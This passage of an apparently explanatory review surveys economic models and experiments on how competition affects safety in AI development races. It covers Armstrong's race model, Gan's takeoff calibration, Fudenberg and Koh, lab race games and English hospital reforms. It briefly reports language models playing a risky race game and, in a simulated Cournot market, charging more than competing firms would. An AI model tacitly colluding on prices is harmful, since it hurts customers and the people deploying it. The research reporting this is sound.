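In the paper's model, each company trains on a mixture of the most useful answers and the safest ones, and the incumbent must include more of the safest answers because its standard is stricter. More data cannot remove this disadvantage, so a challenger with limited data can overtake an incumbent with infinite data.

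The challenger's advantage shrinks quickly as the two standards get closer. Based on a value estimated from real language models, halving the performance gap that the looser standard creates multiplies the data a challenger needs by about 8. Once the gap is small, halving it again multiplies that amount by at least 15. A regulator that watches only the dominant companies would make entry easier, but the paper warns that this could lead to "a race to the bottom for safety".

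The model supports only part of that warning. In it, a less safe challenger can win customers, which could make the average product in use less safe. But the incumbent does not become less careful, because its safety standard never changes. Customers in the model also choose only on performance, so making a product safer does not attract them.

### When a weak rule backfires

A rule could set a minimum level of safety, but its effect depends on who must follow it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that makes a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for customers. The two agree how to divide the revenue, and then each in turn can pay to make the product safer.

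In one example, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. The developer and the specialist split the revenue equally, and each contributes 0.25. A regulator then requires the specialist alone to ensure that the product reaches at least 0.49, slightly below its unregulated level. The developer can now contribute nothing and leave the specialist to meet the minimum. Safety falls to 0.49, the developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, and the specialist's falls almost to zero.

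A stricter rule on both companies works much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the finished product to 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both would have liked to agree to these levels on their own, but neither could trust the other to keep the agreement, so they have a selfish reason to ask for regulation.

Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues simplifying costs and not directly modelling competition among specialists. In Tsoy's model, firms already make up any gap between the provider's safety work and their own targets, so a required minimum below those targets changes nothing. A higher minimum never reduces safety investment, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated specialist adds the same amount of safety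 work however little the developer has done, so it compensates for the developer only when the rule requires it to.

The better model depends on the type of safety. A travel agency can correct a chatbot's bad advice about bookings, and competition gives it a reason to. The agency has neither the means nor much incentive to find out whether the underlying AI model would help someone build a weapon, so a rule aimed only at the agency would do little about that danger.

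## Models in which firms race to be first

When firms race for a single large prize, a careful firm risks getting nothing. In most models of such races, adding rivals makes each firm less careful. The models differ on how strong this effect is and on whether the firms could slow down without a common rule.

### An invented example

Suppose n identical firms are racing to build a powerful technology. Each puts a share x of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the total speed. The winner avoids disaster with probability 1 − x, in which case it collects a prize worth 1. A firm that loses or causes a disaster gets nothing.

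If the other firms' speeds add up to R, a firm that chooses x expects to earn

x(1 − x)/(x + R)

More speed raises its chance of winning but also the chance that it will destroy what it wins. The firm earns most where the two effects balance:

R/[x(x + R)] = 1/(1 − x)

When all the firms choose the same x, R is (n − 1)x, and the equation becomes

x = (n − 1)/(2n − 1)

In this model, the chance of disaster is about 33% with two firms, 40% with three and 44% with five, and it never reaches 50%. A lone firm needs almost no speed, because it wins anyway, so the first rival raises the chance of disaster from about zero to 33%. The second rival adds only 7 percentage points, and the third only 3.

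The firms would all do better if they slowed down together. Two racing firms each expect to earn 1/3, but if both cut their speed to almost nothing, each would expect nearly 1/2. A firm that did this alone would almost certainly lose to a rival that kept even a little speed.

Incumbents and challengers behave differently in this race. A firm with probability p of winning does best by choosing x = (1 − p)/(2 − p), so the firm more likely to win is more careful. The table shows the results for one incumbent and one challenger when the incumbent gets more speed from the same resources.

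| Incumbent's speed advantage | Incumbent's share for speed | Challenger's share for speed | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 17% | 44% | 23% |
| 2 times | 28% | 38% | 32% |
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |

As the challenger catches up, the incumbent becomes less careful and the challenger becomes more careful. The overall risk still rises.

### What the racers know about each other

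Later work on AI races builds on the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016). Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and it avoids disaster with probability s. When μ is large, the most capable team usually wins, so teams gain little by skimping on safety.

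A team earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team succeeds, it earns 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Lower enmity always makes the race safer in this model, and also in the invented example, where an enmity of 0.5 would cut the speed share of two firms from 33% to 20%.

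The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know. The table uses the paper's formulas with e = 1 and μ = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, disaster is always least likely when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team will cut safety to stay in the race if it learns it is weak, or to stay ahead if it learns a rival is close behind. But more information can be safer than a little. With two teams and both e and μ at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they know everyone's.

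Adding teams usually increases the danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

The case in which every team knows every team's capability is the most relevant to a frontier firm with a challenger behind it. In this case the challenger never wins, and the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1 and the challenger narrows the lead from 0.8 to 0.4, the leader's chance of causing a disaster rises from 20% to 60%.

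AI companies publish test results for the models they release, so each knows roughly how capable its rivals' released models are. They know less about rivals' unreleased models, but they can change their plans as they learn more. The teams in this race model, however, choose their safety level once and cannot react.

### Dividing resources among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. The firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and AGI becomes more likely to cause a disaster once someone builds it. In an invented example, two firms put 33% of their combined resources into speed,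 while five firms put in 44%.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of firms passes a critical level, a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but firms race anyway. In an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

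A similar trap appears in the invented example if every firm also loses 1, the value of the prize, when there is a disaster. Each firm then becomes more careful, and x falls to (n − 1)/(3n − 1). With two firms, each expects to gain 0.2. With three, each expects to gain nothing, and with five, each expects to lose 0.14. A firm that dropped out of the five-firm race would do even worse, because it would give up its chance at the prize while the other four would still have a 27% chance of causing a disaster.

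If every firm in the model gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the critical number. Extra resources make a disaster less likely when there are few firms, because they can spend more on safety as well as speed, but more likely when the number of firms is above the critical number. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This would be hard to apply, because the critical number depends on how firms weigh the prize against a disaster, which nobody can measure well.

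They also find that a firm may gain by binding itself to go more slowly, because its rivals then slow down too. In the invented example with two firms, if one binds itself to put 28% into speed instead of 33%, the other's best response is 32%, and the chance of disaster falls from 33% to 30%. The committed firm now expects to earn 0.337 instead of 0.333, while its rival expects 0.362, so each would prefer the other to commit. The commitment has to be binding because once the rival has settled on 32%, the first firm would do best to go back to 33%.

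Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that an entrant can make the race safer if it is publicly funded and puts safety ahead of speed. Such a developer offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private firms to be more careful.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a race speeds up development. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three companies chooses what share of its computing power to devote to research on more capable models and keeps that share fixed. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a company that moves slowly knows more about controlling its models when it reaches each new level of capability.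 A catastrophe at any company wipes out the value of all three.

In the main scenario, the three racing companies put 50% of their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe before then. The common rule that would be best for the companies together limits this research to 0.06% of computing power, which extends the period to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If the rule could delay completion by no more than a year, the lowest possible chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

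#### Why the companies hurry

Gan measures danger by adding up the hazard in each month. Reducing this total by 0.01 raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 1%. A racing company will accept another month of delay only if it reduces the total by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's final value, and κ measures how much the prize depends on arriving early. With three companies, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is about 0.083. Under a common rule, the hurdle is r, or 0.0025, because the companies all arrive together and none can gain on the others.

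A racing company therefore demands 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay as the ordinary loss from waiting would justify. That loss accounts for 0.0025 of the 0.083. Another 0.005 arises because the company ignores the protection its delay gives the other two companies, and the remaining 0.075 comes from the prize.

The prize looks less dominant when measured by its effect on the chance of catastrophe. If the prize no longer depended on speed, that chance would fall from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if each company first began to count all the harm its research could do to the others, that change alone would lower the chance to 33%, leaving only 39% of the gap for the prize to explain. The order of these changes matters because a company that counts only a third of the hazard it creates gives three times as much weight to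 every reason to hurry, including the prize. Averaged over the two orders, the prize explains 65% of the gap, or 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

#### More companies

More companies make the race faster and more dangerous, as the table shows.

| Companies | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
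| Under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 months | 81% |

Under Gan's formula, a lone company would behave as if it were under the common rule, so the first rival again causes most of the increase in the chance of catastrophe, adding 47 percentage points. The second adds 22 and the third adds 6.

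These figures are based on the assumption that the total hazard stays the same if an extra company does research at the same pace as the others. If each company instead adds its own hazard, individual companies may do less research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five companies.

#### Openness, restraint and more safety research

Complete openness would slow the race to the pace the common rule would set. If every company published its capability findings immediately, they would share the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each company's research would also advance all the others, so it would have to take into account all the hazard its research adds.

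Today's open-weight releases are very different, because Moonshot can publish a model while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their latest findings private, and the leaders can still gain by moving faster. Gan also notes that delayed releases restore part of the head start and that findings published at home reach foreign rivals.

Restraint by one company reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. If one of three companies cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring. Rivals may even speed up when one company slows down slightly, if the prize is small compared with the value each company keeps whether it wins or not.

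More safety research does not remove the pressure to hurry either. In Gan's model, when every company must put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, the companies become less cautious and raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to about 54%, but it would fall to 4% if the companies also followed a common rule on speed.

#### What the numbers rest on

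Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the judgment about how much safety knowledge would reduce the risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research, that the prize is half of the value at stake and that companies discount the future by 3% a year. Gan then chose κ so that racing companies would choose to put that share of computing power into capability research. The prize therefore plays a large role in the hurdle mostly because Gan assumed a fast race, since the prize has to account for whatever the other two forces cannot.

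The model's 69-month result depends on its inputs. At a discount rate of 3%, waiting an extra 51 months reduces the value of a company's stake by only about 12%. Gan also excludes customer revenue during the takeoff period from the companies' goals. Investors who wanted a quicker return would prefer a faster common pace.

For some plausible inputs, the calibration fails because no value of κ would make racing companies choose 50%. This happens if the full-speed takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, and Gan cites median forecasts of 9 to 18 months. It also happens if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. Gan argues that the model's figure should be higher than these general forecasts, because the model assumes that a full-speed takeoff is under way. If κ stays at 0.075 and the takeoff period is 12 months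 or less, the calibration fails but the companies still race, at the maximum speed.

### When the leader waits

In Gan's model, companies cannot change speed in response to their rivals. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, and find that self-interest can lead both to hold back.

The model includes a safety threshold, the highest capability AI can reach without creating a risk of disaster. The threshold rises steadily as safety research and institutions improve, but more slowly than the firms can advance at full speed. Once the more capable firm passes it, both firms face a chance of a disaster that would end all their profits, and the chance may grow as that firm gets further ahead of the threshold. The other firm's capability does not add to the risk.

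Each firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's does, with α greater than β. Top speed is 1 and the threshold moves at speed g. If the hazard is a constant λ whenever the leader is above the threshold, there are three regions:

- **λ below (1 − g)(α − β):** the firms race. Even if both could slow down together, the extra profit from racing would be worth more than the safety they would gain.
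- **λ between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α:** racing and restraint are both stable. The two firms would be better off slowing down together, but a firm whose rival will race regardless does best to race too.
- **λ above (1 − g)α:** restraint is stable and constant racing is not. A leader at the threshold would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

Fudenberg and Koh use a more general measure of hazard when the risk rises with distance from the threshold, but the cutoffs are the same. Firms have more reason to show restraint when safety progresses faster, the hazard is greater or they are more patient.

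In the equilibrium with restraint, when one firm is ahead, the follower races to catch up, which adds no danger because it is behind. The leader may continue for a while, but then it pauses until the threshold or its rival reaches it. Once the firms are level and at the threshold, both advance at the threshold's pace. By waiting, the leader gives up some of its advantage but reduces the risk of losing everything. If the threshold is too far below the leader, however, waiting takes too long and the leader keeps racing.

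In this equilibrium, the leader lets a challenger catch up because the two can then hold back together, so the challenger's progress does not make the leader less careful. The model cannot show whether the leader would invest more in safety, because the threshold rises at a fixed rate whatever the firms do.

#### Hidden capabilities

Restraint in the middle region depends on each firm noticing when the other starts racing. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a model and releasing it, during which a firm can race without its rival knowing. By the time the rival sees the new model and starts racing too, the first firm has a lead of (1 − g) times the length of the lag, which the rival can never close.

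A hypothetical example shows how long the lag can be. Suppose a year of full-speed progress multiplies a firm's own profit by about 2.7 (α = 1), while a year of its rival's progress cuts it by about 61% (β = 0.95). The threshold advances at half the top speed, and firms discount the future at 10% a year. The middle region then covers hazards from 0.025 to 0.5 a year. At a hazard of 0.05, or roughly a 5% chance of disaster each year, the firms can sustain restraint if the lag is at most about 7 months. At 0.1, the limit rises to about 19 months, because cheating is more dangerous for the cheater.

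Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, track their internal research. This would not help in the low region, because firms would race even if they could see everything. In the high region, firms can keep from racing however long the lag is.

This can be consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance is safest, because the two models concern different kinds of information. A firm that learns a rival is strong has a reason to cut corners, while one that promptly learns a rival has slowed down has a reason to slow down too, if it can still change course.

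*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop only once and fear that their rival may be reckless and never stop. If each firm thinks its rival is probably reckless, both race until disaster. If each strongly trusts the other, they almost always stop. At intermediate levels of trust, either outcome is possible, and better monitoring can at first make stopping harder, because a firm that will soon see its rival stop is tempted to wait and stop second. If both wait, neither stops. Very fast monitoring removes this problem.

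In *Racing to Ruin*, if the firms trust each other and can observe each other perfectly, competition pushes the technology at least as far as a monopolist would take it, but no further than the point at which a firm would stop if its rival were not advancing it. The argument extends to more than two firms.

### Why the models disagree

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion from Fudenberg and Koh, although both models include a disaster that hits everyone. In Tan's model, the first firm to deploy AGI gains a decisive advantage and the second gets almost nothing. A firm suffers the same harm from a disaster whether it or its rival deploys, so that harm does not affect its decision. A larger potential disaster therefore does not slow the race, but it widens the range of conditions in which firms deploy even though they expect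 a loss from doing so.

| Model | Can firms respond to each other over time? | What does the runner-up get? | Does a worse or likelier disaster slow the race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | No | From nothing to as much as the winner, depending on enmity | Not tested |
| Gan | No, each keeps one speed | A share of the industry's value, but not the prize | Yes, in most cases |
| Tan | Yes, in deciding when to deploy | Almost nothing | No |
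| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Yes, at every moment | Lower profits, with a chance to catch up | Yes |

Tan's result depends on the assumption that the rival will run the same risk if the first firm holds back. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a leader that pauses can prompt its rival to hold back as well, which reduces the danger to both. In the invented example, too, a firm that becomes more careful makes disaster less likely if it wins, which is why a shared loss lowers x. The assumption can also fail in the other direction. A careful incumbent might race harder when new rivals enter if it believes they are more reckless and their victory would therefore be more dangerous than its own.

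Firms' ability to respond to one another also affects how far we can rely on Gan's gap between 18 and 69 months. A 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months means an average hazard of about 0.9 a year. In the invented case above, restraint is the only stable outcome once the hazard exceeds 0.5, so firms facing that much danger would not race constantly. The comparison is rough, because Gan has three firms and puts most of the hazard in the last few months. But it suggests that firms able to watch one another and adjust might avoid part of the race that Gan describes. To do that, they would need to see each other's internal progress, and a new challenger that nobody can monitor would make that harder.

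The size of the prize may matter most in judging how new entrants affect safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the idea of enmity by noting that a firm may not much mind losing if arriving first brings little advantage. Tan finds that either an agreement to share the prize or liability for a disaster could remove the pressure on firms to deploy at an expected loss. In Gan's model, making the prize half as dependent on arriving early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

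Even without any agreement, an entrant can make being first worth less if customers can soon switch to its cheap, nearly-as-good model. Gan treats the number of companies and the prize's sensitivity to arriving early separately, but the same formula can combine them. Going from three companies to four raises the hurdle for a month of delay from about 0.083 to 0.106. If the fourth company also made the prize half as dependent on arriving early, the hurdle would fall to about 0.058, and the race would be slower than it was with three. In this model, an entrant therefore makes the race more dangerous unless it also makes winning less valuable, in which case it could make the race safer. Entry would do little to reduce the value of winning if companies believed that the first to automate AI research would stay ahead permanently.

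## Laboratory experiments on races and markets

Race models assume that firms calculate their best response to rivals. Experiments show what people do when they face similar choices for real money. The closest match to an AI race is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), in which 338 people recruited online played in pairs.

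### A race between two players

Each player ran an imaginary company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned the player 1.4 more points that round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine rounds.

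The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But the winner, unlike the player who came second, could lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner who chose Unsafe half the time in the 60% group therefore had a 30% chance of losing everything.

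The table gives the average points a player would earn in a nine-round race, calculated from these rules, and how often people chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe once, against a rival who is always Safe | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

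At 60% and 90%, the players face the same dilemma as the firms in many race models. They do much better if both stay safe, but each has an incentive to choose Unsafe once, because a half-step lead wins the whole prize. At 10% there is no dilemma, since two reckless players earn slightly more than two careful ones.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses, neither of which the data supported. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to affect behaviour in the race.

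People in the 10% group did choose Unsafe more often. But the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. In regressions controlling for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

People also responded to risk much less than theory predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han modelled which simple strategies would spread if players tended to copy whatever earned the most. The reconstruction of this model in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) predicted Unsafe choices 99% of the time at 10% risk, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%.

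### Copying a rival and falling behind

The main findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing their hypotheses fail. Such findings are more likely to be due to chance.

The strongest pattern was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. Among players who had just chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002), which would raise a 50% chance to 65%. In the preregistered regression, which allows for some pairs being generally less safe than others, the coefficient was less than half as large (0.282, p = 0.057).

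The evidence on race position is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). That would lower a 50% chance to 43%. But this result depends on controlling for the player's first-round choice. Without that control, the coefficient was −0.238 and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113).

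The effect of a lead also depended on the player's own previous move. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect of each step of lead was +0.170 (−0.296 + 0.466), enough to raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 54%. When the researchers estimated a single effect of position for all situations, it was close to zero. The paper's title therefore claims more than the data show, because falling behind was associated with more Unsafe choices mainly when both players had just chosen Safe.

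The rules of the game make it hard to study how being ahead or behind affects players' choices. Players can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than their rivals, so the leaders include many people who were inclined to choose Unsafe anyway. This could hide a real tendency for people to become more careful when they are ahead. A player who is behind can never catch up by choosing Safe, because it is the slowest move.

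Every participant had one rival and competed for the same prize, so the experiment cannot show what happens when another competitor enters or competition becomes stronger. An Unsafe choice also risked disaster only for the player who made it. Pham and colleagues reanalysed the data and got almost identical coefficients, but this checks the calculations and does not replicate the experiment with new players.

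### More rivals and sharper contests

Spadoni and Potters varied the level of competition in *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests*. Players chose only how much risk to take, and more risk gave them a chance of a higher score but also made failure more likely. Contests had either two or eight players. In some, a higher score improved a player's chance of winning, as buying more tickets does in a lottery. In others, the highest score won outright. The number of players and the type of contest reinforced each other, so players were especially inclined to take risks when they had many rivals and the highest score won outright. This fits the race models, in which an extra rival matters more when the prize for being first is large.

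Professional sport provides similar evidence. In *Competition and Risk-Taking*, Gürtler, Struth and Thon (2022) studied biathletes, who combine cross-country skiing with rifle shooting. They modelled risks that improve performance immediately but may lead to a large loss later, much like releasing a product before testing is complete. Competition data and a survey of athletes supported the model's predictions that people take more risk when they face more competitors and that the competitors' relative standing also affects risk-taking.

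Fernández Domingos and Han, summarising earlier tournament experiments, report that people often take more risk when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes most of the reward. A competitor who is behind has little to lose from a gamble if second and last place earn the same reward. A leader usually has more reason to be careful, unless the rival's gamble could succeed. The leader in a yacht race may copy the course of the boat behind, because a change in the wind then helps or hurts both equally. An AI incumbent might similarly match a challenger's early release to protect its lead, even if it would rather wait.

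People who are behind may also put in less effort. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, ran two laboratory experiments based on the theory behind the inverted U. Participants paid for research that could move their technology up a step, and the researchers strengthened competition by reducing what firms with equal technology earned. Those firms then invested more, and firms that were behind invested less. This supports the escape-competition effect and the discouragement effect. Because the researchers controlled the strength of competition, the experiments also avoid a major weakness of the industry data.

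The two findings about laggards are compatible because cutting research and skipping precautions both save money. An AI challenger that loses hope of catching up through research could cut its research budget and also release models with less testing.

### AI agents as players

Pham and colleagues had language models play the race game in groups of two to five. The table shows how often two small OpenAI models chose Unsafe in the larger groups, where each model played against copies of itself.

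| Players | Unsafe choices by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices by GPT-5.4-nano | Points per round for each player if all choose Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% | 0.33 |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% | 0 |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% | −0.2 |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of players grew. But the last column, calculated from the game's payoff formula, shows that adding players also changed the reward for being careful. With five players, each player lost points in a round where everyone chose Safe. Because of this change, and because each figure for the models comes from only 30 races, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of an extra rival.

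Position affected the models differently. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84% and 87%. When the prompt described the company's executive as keen on risk, GPT-5-nano's pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe more often as a leader (63%) than in last place (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect the reversal occurred because players who often chose Unsafe were more likely to be in the lead.

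These descriptions had a far larger effect than the number of players. Switching from the description of the most cautious executive to that of the most risk-seeking one raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well some models understood the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model tested separately, answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but only 22% of questions about how a move would change the state of the race.

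AI players may compete less hard than the experimenter intends. In a simulated market in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), two language models ran rival firms and charged more than theory predicts for competing firms. Such experiments can show how AI agents behave, but they are poor evidence about how a company's managers would respond to a new rival.

### Harm to other people

A race in which players endanger only themselves leaves out harm to others. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) created a laboratory market in which firms could make a product cheaply and harm a third party, or spend more to reduce the harm. In Switzerland, many firms offered the less harmful product and many consumers paid extra for it. This behaviour generally persisted when the market was changed, including when competition among sellers increased.

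The result shows that firms competing for customers don't always ignore harm to strangers, because a firm can earn money by avoiding such harm if enough buyers care about it. But buyers may care less about a small chance of disaster than about harm that a product regularly causes. In a later experiment, Bartling, Valero and Weber found that raising consumers' incomes increased the share of socially responsible purchases. Customers who choose a challenger's AI model because it is cheap may therefore be among the least willing to pay for other people's safety.

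An earlier, much-discussed experiment suggested the opposite. People were more likely to give up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they traded in a market. Later experiments with different designs raised doubts about how robust this finding was and what it meant.

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, tested the wider question of whether competition affects moral behaviour. They had 45 research teams each design an experiment, then randomly assigned 18,123 online participants to the designs. In 41 of the 45 designs, moral behaviour meant honesty, generosity to other participants or giving to charity.

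On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.086 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person from a competitive group would have behaved worse than a randomly chosen person from a comparison group about 52% of the time. The effect varied widely between designs. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that Huber and colleagues estimated, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. The half of the designs that other teams rated highest gave no clear evidence of harm.

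This variation is a reason for caution about any single study, including Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment. A different but equally reasonable design might have produced a much smaller effect or the opposite one.

### From volunteers to firms

The experiments give stronger evidence that people take risks when they are behind than that they are careful when they are ahead. Tournament studies often find that people gamble when they are unlikely to win. In the AI race game, the evidence that leaders are careful depends on which regression is used and on the player's last move. Studies that varied the number of rivals suggest that entry encourages risk-taking most when a narrow lead wins almost everything.

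These results are hard to apply to companies, partly because a leader in the race game has typically been ahead for only a few minutes and has no customers or reputation to protect. None of these experiments gave one player an established business and then let another enter.

The stakes are also small. Participants in the AI race game could earn a bonus of at most £5 for about 20 minutes' work. Unlike volunteers, whom researchers assign to a race, the founders of AI companies chose to enter one, and people who make that choice may be unusually willing to take risks.

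The race game also measures caution rather than safety investment, because its players can be safer only by going more slowly. The biathletes are better stand-ins in one respect, since they are professionals whose careers depend on the outcome. But an athlete who rushes a shot mostly harms their own result.

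## Reforms that raised competition among hospitals and banks

Reforms let researchers study real managers whose mistakes hurt people. They also help with a problem that arose with British patents, where a firm's own success could affect how competitive its market looked. A hospital with a good record, for instance, may draw most of the patients in its area and look like a monopoly. A national reform changes competition for reasons unrelated to any one hospital's record.

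England has twice introduced reforms to increase competition among hospitals. Each reform covered the whole country but mattered more to hospitals with several rivals nearby than to those with none, so researchers compared how death rates changed in the two kinds of area. If the rate fell from 15% to 12% where hospitals had rivals and from 15% to 13% where they did not, researchers would attribute the additional fall of 1 percentage point to the reform. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that death rates in both kinds of area would have changed by the same amount without the reform.

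The main studies count deaths after heart attacks. These deaths are common and hard to hide, and good treatment prevents many of them. Ambulances usually take the patient to the nearest hospital, so a hospital cannot improve its figures by attracting healthier people. But this also means that hospitals do not compete for these patients, who have no chance to compare how safely each hospital treats heart attacks.

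### Competing on price in the 1990s

From 1991, English hospitals competed for bulk contracts to treat local patients. They negotiated prices with public purchasers, who had little information about the quality of care. *Competition and quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that more competition was associated with shorter waiting times but more deaths from heart attacks. The paper concluded that hospitals had shortened waiting times, which purchasers could see, by cutting quality that nobody measured.

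Ministers promoted competition until 1995, then played it down, and discouraged it after 1997, according to the University of Bristol's *Propper C, Burgess S & Gossage D, (2003)*, which summarises an earlier version of the study. These changes gave the researchers a further check. The gap in death rates between the most and least competitive areas was widest around 1995. Over the whole period, the harm from competition more than cancelled out the lives saved by better technology. Hospital Healthcare, a trade publication, put that gain from technology at 7%.

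Overall quality may not have fallen, because hospitals could have improved the services for which purchasers were more likely to switch. The size of the effect is also odd, since most experts believe this market never gave hospitals strong financial reasons to change.

### Fixed prices after 2006

In January 2006, patients who needed planned treatment gained the right to choose among at least four hospitals. The government set a fixed price for each type of treatment and paid it to whichever hospital the patient chose. It also published information about waiting times and quality.

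Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011), in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, followed 433,325 heart-attack patients from 2002 to 2008. They measured competition by how evenly hospitals around each family doctor's practice shared the market for five common planned operations. Death rates were falling at about the same pace in competitive and uncompetitive areas before the reform, but fell faster in competitive areas afterwards. The fall was 0.39 percentage points a year faster where four hospitals shared the market equally than where two did. The average death rate over the period was 13.8%. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the reform prevented about 300 heart-attack deaths a year. The effect disappeared when they replaced their measure of hospital competition with one of competition among local secondary schools, as it should if hospital competition was the cause.

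Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013) reached a similar result in *Death by Market Power* by comparing hospitals' records before and after the reform. According to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016), heart-attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least. The gap in deaths from all causes was similar. Hospitals facing more competition did not spend measurably more, and the researchers valued the lives saved at about $479 million a year.

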